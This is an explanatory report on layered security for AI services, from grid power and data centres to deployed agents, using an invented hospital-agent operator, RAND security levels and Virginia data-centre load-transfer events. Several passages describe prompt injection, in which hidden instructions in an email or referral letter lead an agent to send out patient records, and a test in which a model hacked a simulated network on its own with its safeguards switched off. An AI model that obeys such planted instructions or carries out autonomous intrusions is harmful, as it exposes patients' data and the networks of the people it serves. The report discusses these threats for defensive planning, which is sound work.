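# Layered security frameworks for AI systems, from energy supply to deployed applications

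## What a layered security framework for AI is

A layered security framework divides an AI service into the things it depends on. For each of them, it states what needs protection, which measures provide it, and what evidence shows that the measures work. For example, when a doctor asks a chatbot a question, the answer comes from a model, which is a very large file of numbers learned from texts and images. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which draws its electricity from a grid.

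A problem at any level can affect the user. Lee reports in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fault in network devices caused a five-hour outage in one region of Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, in 2021 and cost the company $34 million in revenue. Lee also describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of power equipment for data centres. The intruders reached Bender's account and banking data, and the incident affected the power and operations of a data centre. Neither incident was specific to AI, but an AI service in an affected data centre would have gone down with everything else there. An application at the top of the stack can also fail while every machine beneath it works correctly. For example, an agent, which is an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as answer questions, may obey an instruction hidden in an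 email and forward a patient's file to a stranger.

The people who guard these levels mostly work for different organisations. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 developers of large models and used public documents from November 2022 onwards to map about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, own, regulate or compete with one another. (The number falls to about 4,500 without those that appear fewer than three times, and private deals are missing altogether.) They argue that researchers understand the layers of AI fairly well but the links between the organisations much less. This gap matters for security because a shock at one supplier can spread to everyone downstream, and because responsibility for a harm is split when many firms contributed to it. Responsibility can also be split inside a single company. The Cloud Security Alliance's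 *How to Secure AI in the Enterprise* gives the example of an authorised user entering a malicious prompt. Data may leak even though nobody has stolen an identity, and no single security team is responsible for the risk.

*AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. A layered framework mainly covers security of AI, which means protecting the AI system itself. It may also include security with AI, such as AI tools that detect intruders. Security from AI is harder to separate from security of AI, because an agent controlled by an attacker is both compromised and dangerous.

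The numerical examples below use an invented company, called the example operator. It leases a 60-megawatt data centre, trains its own model there with 400 billion parameters (learned numbers, also called weights), and sells hospitals an agent that runs on the model. At full load the site uses 1,440 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. The weights, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The operator therefore has to protect both a site too large to hide and weights that fit in a pocket. It also controls little of what it relies on. A utility runs the substation, the landlord maintains the generators and the locks, outside firms sell it data, and each hospital decides which records the agent may open.

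### Two meanings of "layer"

In security, "layer" has two meanings. It can be a part of a stack on which other parts depend, as an AI model depends on chips and the chips depend on a power supply. It can also be one of several safeguards against the same threat, such as a bank's guard, vault and alarm. Using several safeguards this way is usually called defence in depth. The *defense-in-depth* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines both meanings, describing a strategy that sets up "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". Under Oman's official definition, included in Fraunhofer's collection *Defence in Depth*, the extra layers are there in case a single security component fails.

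The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses "layer" to mean a safeguard. It describes four tiers of assurance for agents: hazard analysis and testing before deployment, measures during training, checks while the agent runs, and analysis of failures afterwards. Each tier is meant to catch some of the problems the others miss. An agent could run without any of these tiers, but less safely.

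A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose the example operator's service needs five stack layers, each of which works 99 percent of the time, and suppose they fail independently. The service works only when all five do:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

That is almost 18 days of failure a year, against fewer than four for any one layer alone. Now suppose the operator has five safeguards against one kind of attack, each of which misses a tenth of attempts, again independently. An attack succeeds only when all five miss it:

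0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

One attempt in 100,000 gets through. Adding a layer to the stack multiplies in another way to fail, and adding a safeguard multiplies in another chance to stop the attack. (The second result leans heavily on independence, and real safeguards often share a weakness.)

The number of safeguards an operator has therefore depends on the threat, even though the stack always has five layers. If a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to the agent, generators and server-hall locks don't help, but the operator can train the model to ignore such instructions and restrict what the agent may do without a human's approval. Those are two safeguards in two layers. Against a power cut, batteries and generators are two safeguards in the same layer, energy, and a second site, if there is one, would be a third. A company that advertises "five layers of security"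 may be describing its stack truthfully and still have only one safeguard, or none, against the attack that worries a customer. The only way to find out is to count the safeguards against each threat separately.

The stack also gives attackers more places to start. In *The AI Tech Stack*, Walden and Lynch describe how a poisoned training set can corrupt a model, which then behaves unpredictably inside an application and affects the public. Below, "layer" always means a part of the stack, and "safeguard" or "control" means a barrier against a threat.

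### How existing frameworks divide the stack

Several bodies have published divisions of their own. They disagree partly because they set out to do different jobs.

The oldest framework compared here comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) sorts its advice into three layers, from general to specific: cybersecurity for any computer system that hosts AI, practices specific to AI, and practices for particular sectors such as health or cars. The example operator would use the general layer for its servers, the AI-specific layer for data poisoning and the sectoral layer for medical devices. The framework suits an organisation that already has a security department and wants to know what AI adds. It is less useful for working out what depends on what. The AI-specific layer assumes "a trusted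 hardware infrastructure", and the paper discusses energy mainly as an industry that uses AI, with a power outage as one example of a threat.

Walden and Lynch, writing in 2025 for the Paladin Global Institute, the research arm of an investment firm, divide the technology itself into five layers: data, model, infrastructure, application and governance. They start from an earlier "AI triad" of algorithms, computing power and data, which they consider too simple for systems that businesses now rely on. They compare their layers to the OSI model, the seven-layer diagram used to teach network engineers how computers communicate. The infrastructure layer includes energy, data centres and chips. They give the data and model layers the highest priority because corruption there spreads to every layer above. That reasoning holds for corruption and theft, but the order would be nearly reversed for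 availability, as they concede when they note that the whole stack fails without chips or power.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, gives energy its own layer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026 he described AI as a "five-layer cake", and his later essay, *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), names the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He writes that every application pulls on all the layers beneath it, "all the way down to the power plant". This is the clearest account of dependence among the frameworks, but it was never meant as a security framework. NVIDIA's report of the Davos talk, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, is about jobs, investment and construction. Huang's list has no data layer, which a description of what the world must build has no obvious need for, but a security framework needs one because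 an attacker might corrupt the data.

RAND, the American research institute, organises AI security by phases of a system's life. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) follows a system through four phases, which RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* names as design, develop, deploy and operate. The design phase covers the inputs: algorithms, data, people and computing power, with energy as one ingredient of computing power. Organising by phase is sensible because a control that nobody maintains after launch soon stops working. But the phases do not separate the work very well, since 11 of the 15 families of controls in RAND's overview appear in all four. RAND repeats them on purpose because access control for a training cluster differs from access control for a finished product. Still, the phases leave most of the question of who guards what unanswered.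 RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* comes closer to a stack, with separate lists for algorithms, computing, data and people.

| Part of the system | Polemi and Praça | Walden and Lynch | Huang | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power outage as an example threat | Inside infrastructure | Own layer | An input to computing power |
| Hardware and data centre | General cybersecurity layer | Infrastructure layer | Two layers: chips, infrastructure | Design phase, as computing power |
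| Data | AI-specific layer | Own layer | No layer | Design phase, as an input |
| Model | AI-specific layer | Own layer | Own layer | Mainly the develop phase |
| Application | AI-specific and sectoral layers | Own layer | Own layer | Deploy and operate phases |

Other frameworks divide the system differently. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) has seven layers, including infrastructure, data, model, and the execution and control of agents. Lee proposes six for data centres: hardware and compute, network and storage, model and data, software and application, physical access, and geopolitics. The first four are parts of the system, but physical access is a way in and geopolitics is a kind of adversary. The layers also overlap, and Lee notes that training data needs protection at three of them. Lee counts power and cooling among a data centre's five main components but gives neither a security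 layer.

### The five layers used here

No official framework covers everything from the power grid to AI agents. The division below is a synthesis that takes a separate energy layer from Huang and a separate data layer from Walden and Lynch, and merges Huang's chips and infrastructure layers into one.

- Energy: the grid connection, the substation, and the generators and batteries that stand in for them.
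- Hardware and data centre: the chips, servers, networks, cooling and building.
- Data: whatever the model learns from in training or looks up when it answers.
- Model development: the code, people and computers that train and test the model, and the weights that come out.
- Application: the product that customers use, including the agent, its tools and its permissions.

Energy is a separate layer because the example operator's engineers can replace a failed server but cannot repair the utility's substation, and the people who can repair it probably don't know what model weights are. A firm that rents computing by the hour could reasonably combine energy and hardware into one set of questions for its cloud provider, but the example operator cannot, because it leases an entire site. Data is a separate layer because an attacker can plant bad examples in a training set without touching the operator's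 machines or code.

The list is roughly in order of dependence, but data and hardware both feed into the model and neither clearly depends on the other. Cen and colleagues prefer to speak of a network, because a firm may be both supplier and customer, and because data from users often goes back into improving the models they use. The hospitals at the end of the example operator's chain would also be at its start if the operator trained its next model on their corrections to the agent's work.

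This list has no separate layer for governance, which means setting rules, assigning responsibility and checking results. *The Governance Layer*, the Paladin Global Institute's 2026 extension of the original primer, adds one. It argues that the designers of the internet's layered models left governance out and that the gaps have caused problems ever since. This is a serious argument, because people tend to neglect what a diagram leaves out. But the same document describes governance as work done within each layer and across them, a description that is a better fit for a task than a component. The chips, for example, would keep running without it. A separate layer could also lead the people who run the generators or buy the data to conclude that governance is someone else's job. It is better to ask in every layer who decides, who answers for a failure and who checks, and to ask again where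 layers meet, because two organisations may each assume that the other is responsible there.

### Security, resilience, control and assurance

Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, the three properties that Polemi and Praça also use. For the example operator, a thief who copied the weights would compromise confidentiality, someone who altered them would compromise integrity, and someone who cut the hospitals off from the agent would compromise availability.

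Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover quickly, after a fault or an attack. NIST includes accidents and natural events as well as deliberate attacks, so a storm that brings down a power line tests resilience just as sabotage does. If the operator's batteries power the site until the generators start, and the hospitals' service isn't interrupted, the site was resilient to that storm. Security and resilience both include availability, but they can also conflict. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another city helps the operator recover from a fire, but it also adds a place from which the weights could be stolen.

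A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. NIST describes a *security control* as a "safeguard or countermeasure". A lock is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve any export of a model's weights.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, based on evidence that someone else can examine. NIST's wording, adapted from an international standard, is "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Of the terms in this section, assurance and control are the two people confuse most often. The landlord's generator is a control, but the landlord's word that it works is not enough for assurance. A signed record of last month's full-load test, open to a hospital's auditor, is the right kind of evidence, but it supports only claims that match what was tested. If the generator carried 60 megawatts for one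 hour, the operator has grounds for confidence about a one-hour outage, but not yet about a two-day one.

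## Setting the scope: assets, responsibilities, threats and protection levels

Before an operator buys controls or collects evidence, it has to decide what it is protecting, and from whom. The work has five steps:

1. List the assets in each layer, including every copy.
2. For each asset, write down who owns it, who runs it and who may inspect it.
3. Name the attackers and accidents to plan for.
4. Choose a level of protection.
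5. Write down the risk that remains, and have someone with the authority to accept it sign.

An operator that starts at step 4 chooses a protection level before it has counted its assets. The sequence combines different sources, and its steps on attackers and levels follow RAND. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives a shorter sequence for the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls: scope, select, implement and assess.

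### Listing the assets

An asset is anything whose theft, corruption or loss would harm the operator or its customers. The example operator will readily think of its grid connection, servers, training data, weights and agent, but it may forget its staff and their know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' heads, and that a thief would go after each in a different way. It suggests asking how large an asset is, who needs it, where it is kept and whether outsiders could infer it. The operator's weights are a large file that few people need to read in full, so it can keep them in one guarded place, but the best idea behind them might be short enough to pass on in conversation.

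Each copy of a model's weights needs its own line in the asset inventory, because a thief only has to reach the worst-guarded one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public service, and a customer's own machines. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, adds that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. The operator might find one copy on the training cluster, one on the servers that handle requests from hospitals, one in backup and two on research machines.

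### Dividing the responsibilities

Cloud companies have long used a shared responsibility rule, under which the provider secures the buildings and servers and the customer secures the accounts and data it puts there. The AI Controls Matrix extends this rule to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) first released it with 243 controls, and the current version, 1.1, has 247. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported the update in June and described the accompanying assessment and audit materials as at least as important as the extra controls.

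The matrix is a spreadsheet with one control per row and a column for its owner. Bregkou lists five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, a firm that connects models to other services), application provider and AI customer. Some controls belong to a single role and some are shared, as Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains. Applied to the example operator, the roles work out like this:

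| Party | Who it is here | Role in the matrix | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | The local grid company | None | Maintain the substation, restore supply |
| Landlord | Owner of the leased site | Fits loosely under cloud service provider | Maintain generators, cooling and locks |
| Cloud provider | Nobody | Cloud service provider | Secure servers and networks; here the operator must do it |
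| Model developer | The operator | Model provider | Protect the weights, test the model |
| Application builder | The operator | Application provider, orchestrated service provider | Limit what the agent's tools can do |
| Customer | The hospitals | AI customer | Decide which records the agent may open |

Because the operator rents no cloud servers, it fills three of the matrix's five roles and most of a fourth, and it can't treat the "cloud service provider" rows as another company's responsibility. The matrix has no role for a utility, so the operator has to add rows for one.

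Step 2 also covers who runs an asset and who may inspect it, because knowing who owns it is not enough. If the lease gives the operator no right to attend the landlord's generator tests or see the results, the operator depends on a control it cannot verify, and it should find this out before it signs. If the utility refuses inspection altogether, the operator has to rely on published outage records and plan for the worst outage in them.

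Shared controls, such as those on access to patient records, need the most care. When a nurse leaves a hospital, the hospital has to close her account, and the operator has to make sure that the agent stops acting on her behalf. Each can do its part badly while believing that the other is handling the problem. Writing "shared" in the owner column doesn't prevent this, so the operator should split the control into two tasks, name a person responsible for each, and name a third to check once a month that closed accounts really lose access.

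### Attackers and accidents

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 likely stops them |
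| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers, gangs making a modest effort | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, with state support | $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most |
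| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most |

Insiders fall under OC3, so SL2 does not cover them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. Aiming only for SL2 is therefore not a reason for an operator to trust its own staff.

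To set the levels, RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. It scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. A defence against an attack first appears at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only companies that plan for attacks by states need to include them.

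This scale is less certain at its upper levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also suspects that its scores for states are too low, since most state attacks never become public.

The scale has two gaps that matter for a layered framework. First, RAND wrote it for the theft of weights and did not cover sabotage or outages. The table below for the example operator applies the scale to other layers, so it uses RAND's attacker classes but not its lists of measures. Second, the scale does not cover accidents. A storm can't be rated by budget, so the operator should describe it by how long it lasts and how often it comes, for example "the grid connection fails for two days, once in ten years" rather than "power problems".

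### How AI changes the threat estimate

RAND's scores date from 2024, and its classes assume that skill costs money. That assumption is now much weaker for attacks over a network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

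The network was not an easy target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its designers had modelled the threats to it, put the design through a security review, and had not deliberately added a way in. But other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

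For the example operator, the safeguards matter a good deal against attackers who use the public product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving disallowed hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards matter less against someone who has stolen a model's weights and can run it without restrictions. The missing defenders matter too, but the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the operator's staff read the security logs once a day, an attack at that speed could start and finish between two readings.

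A second evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports less complete success. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. On challenges rated hard, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The cost is what upsets the old estimate most. An OC1 budget of $1,000 pays for five runs at the median price, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 pays for 59. Suppose that a real, defended network is so much harder that each run has only a 5 percent chance. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of 59 succeeds would be

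1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Runs of one model against one network are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower. Repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, and RAND had already warned that its scores describe a single operation and that many attempts add up. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

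It is reasonable to plan for one class higher wherever an attack can arrive over a network, though this is a judgement and nobody has measured how large the step should be. Attacks that need someone on the site can stay in their current class, because attackers can't get a badge, a van or a job on the landlord's maintenance team from a cheap model.

### Choosing a level, and what it costs

SL5, the top of the scale, is the least settled level. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A non-profit task force of engineers from AI labs, government and data centres has since tried to specify it, and published a first draft in March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US catalogue of controls, and starts with those that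 take years to meet, such as special buildings, chips with particular security features and vetted staff. It calls for a network with no outside connections and, inside it, a further enclosure for machines that handle the model weights. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could have SL5 running within six months of deciding to adopt it.

The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, similarly argue for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. They disclose that some of them work for firms that would gain business from their recommendations. For now, customers should not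 accept "SL5" as a description of any product on sale.

RAND doesn't put prices on the levels, but says that cost and effort rise significantly with each. For example, SL3 has two independent layers of protection around the weights, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. Much of the burden comes from restrictions on how staff work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at SL3, and expect SL4 and SL5 to reshape an organisation, with isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

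A higher protection level can also make a service worse. SL5 puts security before availability and forbids engineers from plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. This rule makes sense for a lab guarding an unreleased model but is less suitable for a hospital that needs its agent back online.

For these reasons, setting the same level for every layer is usually wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its know-how, because it expects attackers to prefer the weights. But levels can differ only so far. RAND stresses that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If the weights need SL3, every route to them does too, including the server hall, the backup and the landlord's technicians. The operator should therefore choose a level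 for each asset, then work out what each layer needs.

### The example operator's scoping table

| Layer | Owner | Worst credible event | Target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Utility: substation. Landlord: generators, batteries | The grid connection fails for two days | Hospital service continues for 48 hours; SL2 for control systems | Signed test at the load and for the time claimed |
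| Hardware and data centre | Landlord: building, locks, cooling. Operator: servers | A technician with a valid badge takes drives that hold the weights | SL3 | Report of a staged break-in; door logs matched to work orders |
| Data | Suppliers: data before purchase. Hospitals: patient records | A gang steals patient records, or a purchased batch contains planted examples | SL3 for patient records, SL2 for purchased data | Intrusion test; record of where each batch came from |
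| Model development | Operator | An employee or a criminal group copies the weights | SL3 | List of people with access; outside team's attempt to steal a dummy file |
| Application | Operator: agent. Hospitals: permissions | Instructions hidden in referral letters make the agent send out records from many hospitals | SL3 | Attack tests on the current release; each hospital's signed permissions |

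Careful scoping can greatly reduce the energy target. Powering the whole 60-megawatt site for 48 hours would take 2,880 megawatt-hours. But most of that load is training, which can pause, and the hospitals need only the agent. If serving them takes 6 megawatts, the operator needs 288 megawatt-hours, a tenth as much. The operator also has to be able to switch off the rest of the load quickly, and the test should include that.

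The application would have been at SL2 before the adjustment for AI. Hospitals reach the agent over the internet, and patient records are worth money to criminals. The weights stay at SL3 because the model is valuable but, in the operator's view, not something an intelligence agency would spend a year on. If its next model were much better at hacking or biology, the operator would have to revise both that view and the hardware row.

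SL2 for purchased data is the weakest entry. The operator can't inspect its suppliers' systems, and Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting planted content an unsolved research problem. The operator could enter SL4 instead, but nobody could produce evidence that the data met that level.

The remaining risks go into a separate list of accepted risks. The operator's chief executive can accept that an OC4 attacker would probably get the weights, since the company would bear most of that loss. Only each hospital can accept a three-day outage on behalf of its patients. Before it does, the operator has to tell it about the 48-hour limit, and the hospital needs a way to work without the agent. Every entry should include a name, a date and an event that reopens it, such as a new model release or a result like AISI's.

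### Common scoping errors

Most mistakes in a scope leave traces that an outsider can find in a day or two.

- The asset list misses copies. A search of the storage systems turns up a file of about 800 gigabytes on a machine that nobody listed.
- A shared control has no real owner. Ask the landlord and the operator separately who cancels a departed technician's badge, and each names the other.
- The scope lists attackers and no accidents. Last year's outages don't match any row.
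- A supplier with access to the weights is missing. The accounts with administrator rights include a backup or monitoring firm that appears nowhere in the table.
- Someone chose the level for its sound. Every row has the same number, and the person responsible can't name an attack that the next level down would let through.
- The evidence is about something else. The certificate gives the address of another building, or the attack test used last year's model.
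- The threat estimate is old. If the document has no entry for AI-run attacks, or the newest test it cites is from 2024, its authors probably copied the attacker list from an earlier project.

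## The energy layer

The example operator's target for the energy layer is 48 hours of hospital service without the grid. That covers only one of three questions that people often merge when they discuss AI and electricity:

- Does the AI service keep its power? This matters most to the hospitals, and it depends on the grid connection, batteries and generators.
- Does the data centre endanger the grid? This matters to everyone else on the grid, and it depends on how the site's equipment reacts when voltage or frequency changes.
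- How much energy does the site use? This matters for cost, emissions and local supply, and a meter can answer most of it.

A data centre's backup power can work for the companies inside and still cause problems for the grid. On 22 July 2026 a power line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres switched to their own generators, as designed. The switch was the largest unexpected transfer of load in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC.

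### Whether energy belongs in an AI security framework

The argument for leaving energy out is that utilities and their regulators already look after it, and have decades of experience in keeping the power on. Another reason is that energy efficiency, which gets most of the public attention, isn't a security property, since a wasteful data centre may still be secure.

The point about efficiency is right, so the example operator sets no security target for energy use. The point about regulators is weaker. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, but according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, in August 2026 those standards did not yet apply to data centres, crypto mines and similar customers, which regulators call computational loads. Regulators also protect the grid as a whole, not individual customers.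 If a grid operator disconnects a data centre to prevent a wider blackout, it has done its job, but the hospitals lose their agent unless the site can run without the grid.

Energy also belongs in the framework for a practical reason. The battery settings and training schedules that determine how a site behaves are inside the data centre, where the utility can't see them unless someone shares them. The framework should therefore include the first two questions.

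The first question has become harder to answer from past outages. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst modeled case, PJM would be short of supply on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning criterion. A shortage somewhere in the region might not affect a particular site, but an operator that expects to start its generators once in ten years should ask what would happen if it had to start them every month.

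The grid operator may also order a site onto backup power. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that PJM received approval to curtail data centres "as a last resort" during a heat wave. On 2 July, PJM warned large customers in three areas that they might have to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, though ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, notes that no order followed. The example operator should add such an order to its list of events. Fifteen minutes is enough to save a training run's progress and start the generators if somebody is on duty to receive the warning.

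### How a routine fault moves data centres to backup power

The second question is less familiar, because a grid usually has to prepare for losing power stations, and here it loses customers. The sequence runs as follows:

1. Something breaks on a high-voltage line. The short circuit pulls down the voltage over a wide area until automatic switches isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second.
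2. In each data centre, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries or a flywheel, takes over. The servers keep running.
3. The line's switches close again to test whether the fault has gone, since many faults clear by themselves. If this one hasn't, the voltage dips again.
4. Controls in some data centres count the dips. After a set number, typically three in a minute, they move the site to backup power and leave it there until a person switches it back.
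5. Power stations are now producing more than customers use, so the grid's frequency rises. The lines carry less power, so the voltage rises too.
6. The high voltage can cause further data centres to transfer.

The counter in step 4 is sensible because three dips in a minute look to a data centre's engineers like the start of something worse, and switching to backup has little downside for them. POWER Magazine points out that the industry copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites trip together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats many safeguards at once, but it is unusual because every safeguard does what its owner wanted.

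The type of UPS also matters. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that an ordinary battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A diesel rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel to supply power while it starts an engine, usually keeps the load on the engine until someone transfers it back by hand. A site with rotary units can therefore stay off the grid after a single voltage dip, even without a counter.

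### The Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

NERC's review describes how about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, after a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The failure and the switches' repeated attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, for a total of about a third of a second, and voltage fell to 25 to 40 percent of normal. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. The data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected the load.

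The July 2026 event began in a similar way. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM and the utility Dominion. A conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. The line's protection worked correctly, clearing the fault each time within two or three cycles of the 60-hertz current. Data centres with a combined load of 2,970 megawatts transferred to backup, the voltage rose, and another 1,099 megawatts of load then transferred.

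| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Lightning arrester | Conductor fitting |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | 3,869 MW (Dominion's estimate) |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

Published figures for the size of the 2026 load drop differ slightly. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, Dominion's before-and-after comparison gives 3,869, and PJM's load across its region fell by 3,779. PJM now uses "nearly 3.9 GW". Early press reports, including POWER Magazine's, gave 3 gigawatts, which is close to the size of the first wave alone. The timing is less certain than the size, because Dominion puts the second wave at 7:57:40 but PJM's data show the full drop almost a minute earlier.

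PJM has also described the severity of the July event in two ways. In August its news site reported no significant effects on reliability, and PJM had the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the standards allow. In November, when PJM asked for new rules, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) described "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The August account fairly describes the outcome, while the November one concerns what a larger event might do. Larger events are plausible because the two main data-centre clusters in northern Virginia have separate peaks that add up to about 6,430 megawatts, and the July event involved the equivalent of 60 percent of that. PJM serves around 10 gigawatts of large computational load today and forecasts additions of up to 30 gigawatts by 2030.

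### Estimating the effect on frequency

A rough estimate needs one division:

frequency rise ≈ lost load ÷ frequency response

Frequency response is the amount of power that the grid's generators and other equipment adjust automatically for a given change in frequency. The minimum that NERC sets for the eastern grid has been around 1,000 megawatts per 0.1 hertz in recent years. On that figure, losing 3,869 megawatts would raise the frequency by

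3,869 ÷ 1,000 × 0.1 ≈ 0.39 Hz

The actual rise was about 0.09 hertz, less than a quarter of the estimate, because the published minimum is a floor and the grid did much better. Running the division backwards gives a response of about 4,200 megawatts per 0.1 hertz in 2026 and 3,200 in 2024. (Both assume a starting frequency of exactly 60 hertz. If only the first wave had left when the frequency peaked in 2026, that figure would also be about 3,200.)

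With the lower of these values, losing all 10 gigawatts of PJM's large computational load at once would raise the frequency by about 0.3 hertz, and with NERC's minimum it would raise it by 1 hertz. Neither number is a forecast, because the response isn't constant and generators may trip for other reasons. The formula also leaves out voltage, so an operator that looked only at frequency would underestimate the danger. Voltage is a local problem, and it spread the 2026 event from one group of data centres to another.

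For the example operator's 60 megawatts, the estimated rise is about 0.002 hertz, too small to notice. About 65 such sites would have to act together to reproduce the 2026 event. A site's own incident records are therefore poor evidence on the second question, because they can accurately show that its transfer did no harm.

### Power swings from training

A large training run can disturb the grid even when nothing malfunctions. Thousands of chips each process their own share of the data, stop to exchange results, and start again. They draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results, and because they do this in sync, the whole site's demand rises and falls. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported swings of tens of megawatts when many chips sped up or slowed down at once.

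The frequency of a load's power swings matters as well as their size. Groups of generators in a large grid can oscillate against each other, typically between once every ten seconds and a few times a second, and a load that pulses at a matching rate can reinforce the oscillation. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) warn that such pulses could physically damage grid equipment. They used production data from training runs to describe the problem, and tested remedies on real hardware and in a simulator. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC reports that it has also observed significant oscillations from large loads, and that these develop within seconds, too fast for control room operators to respond.

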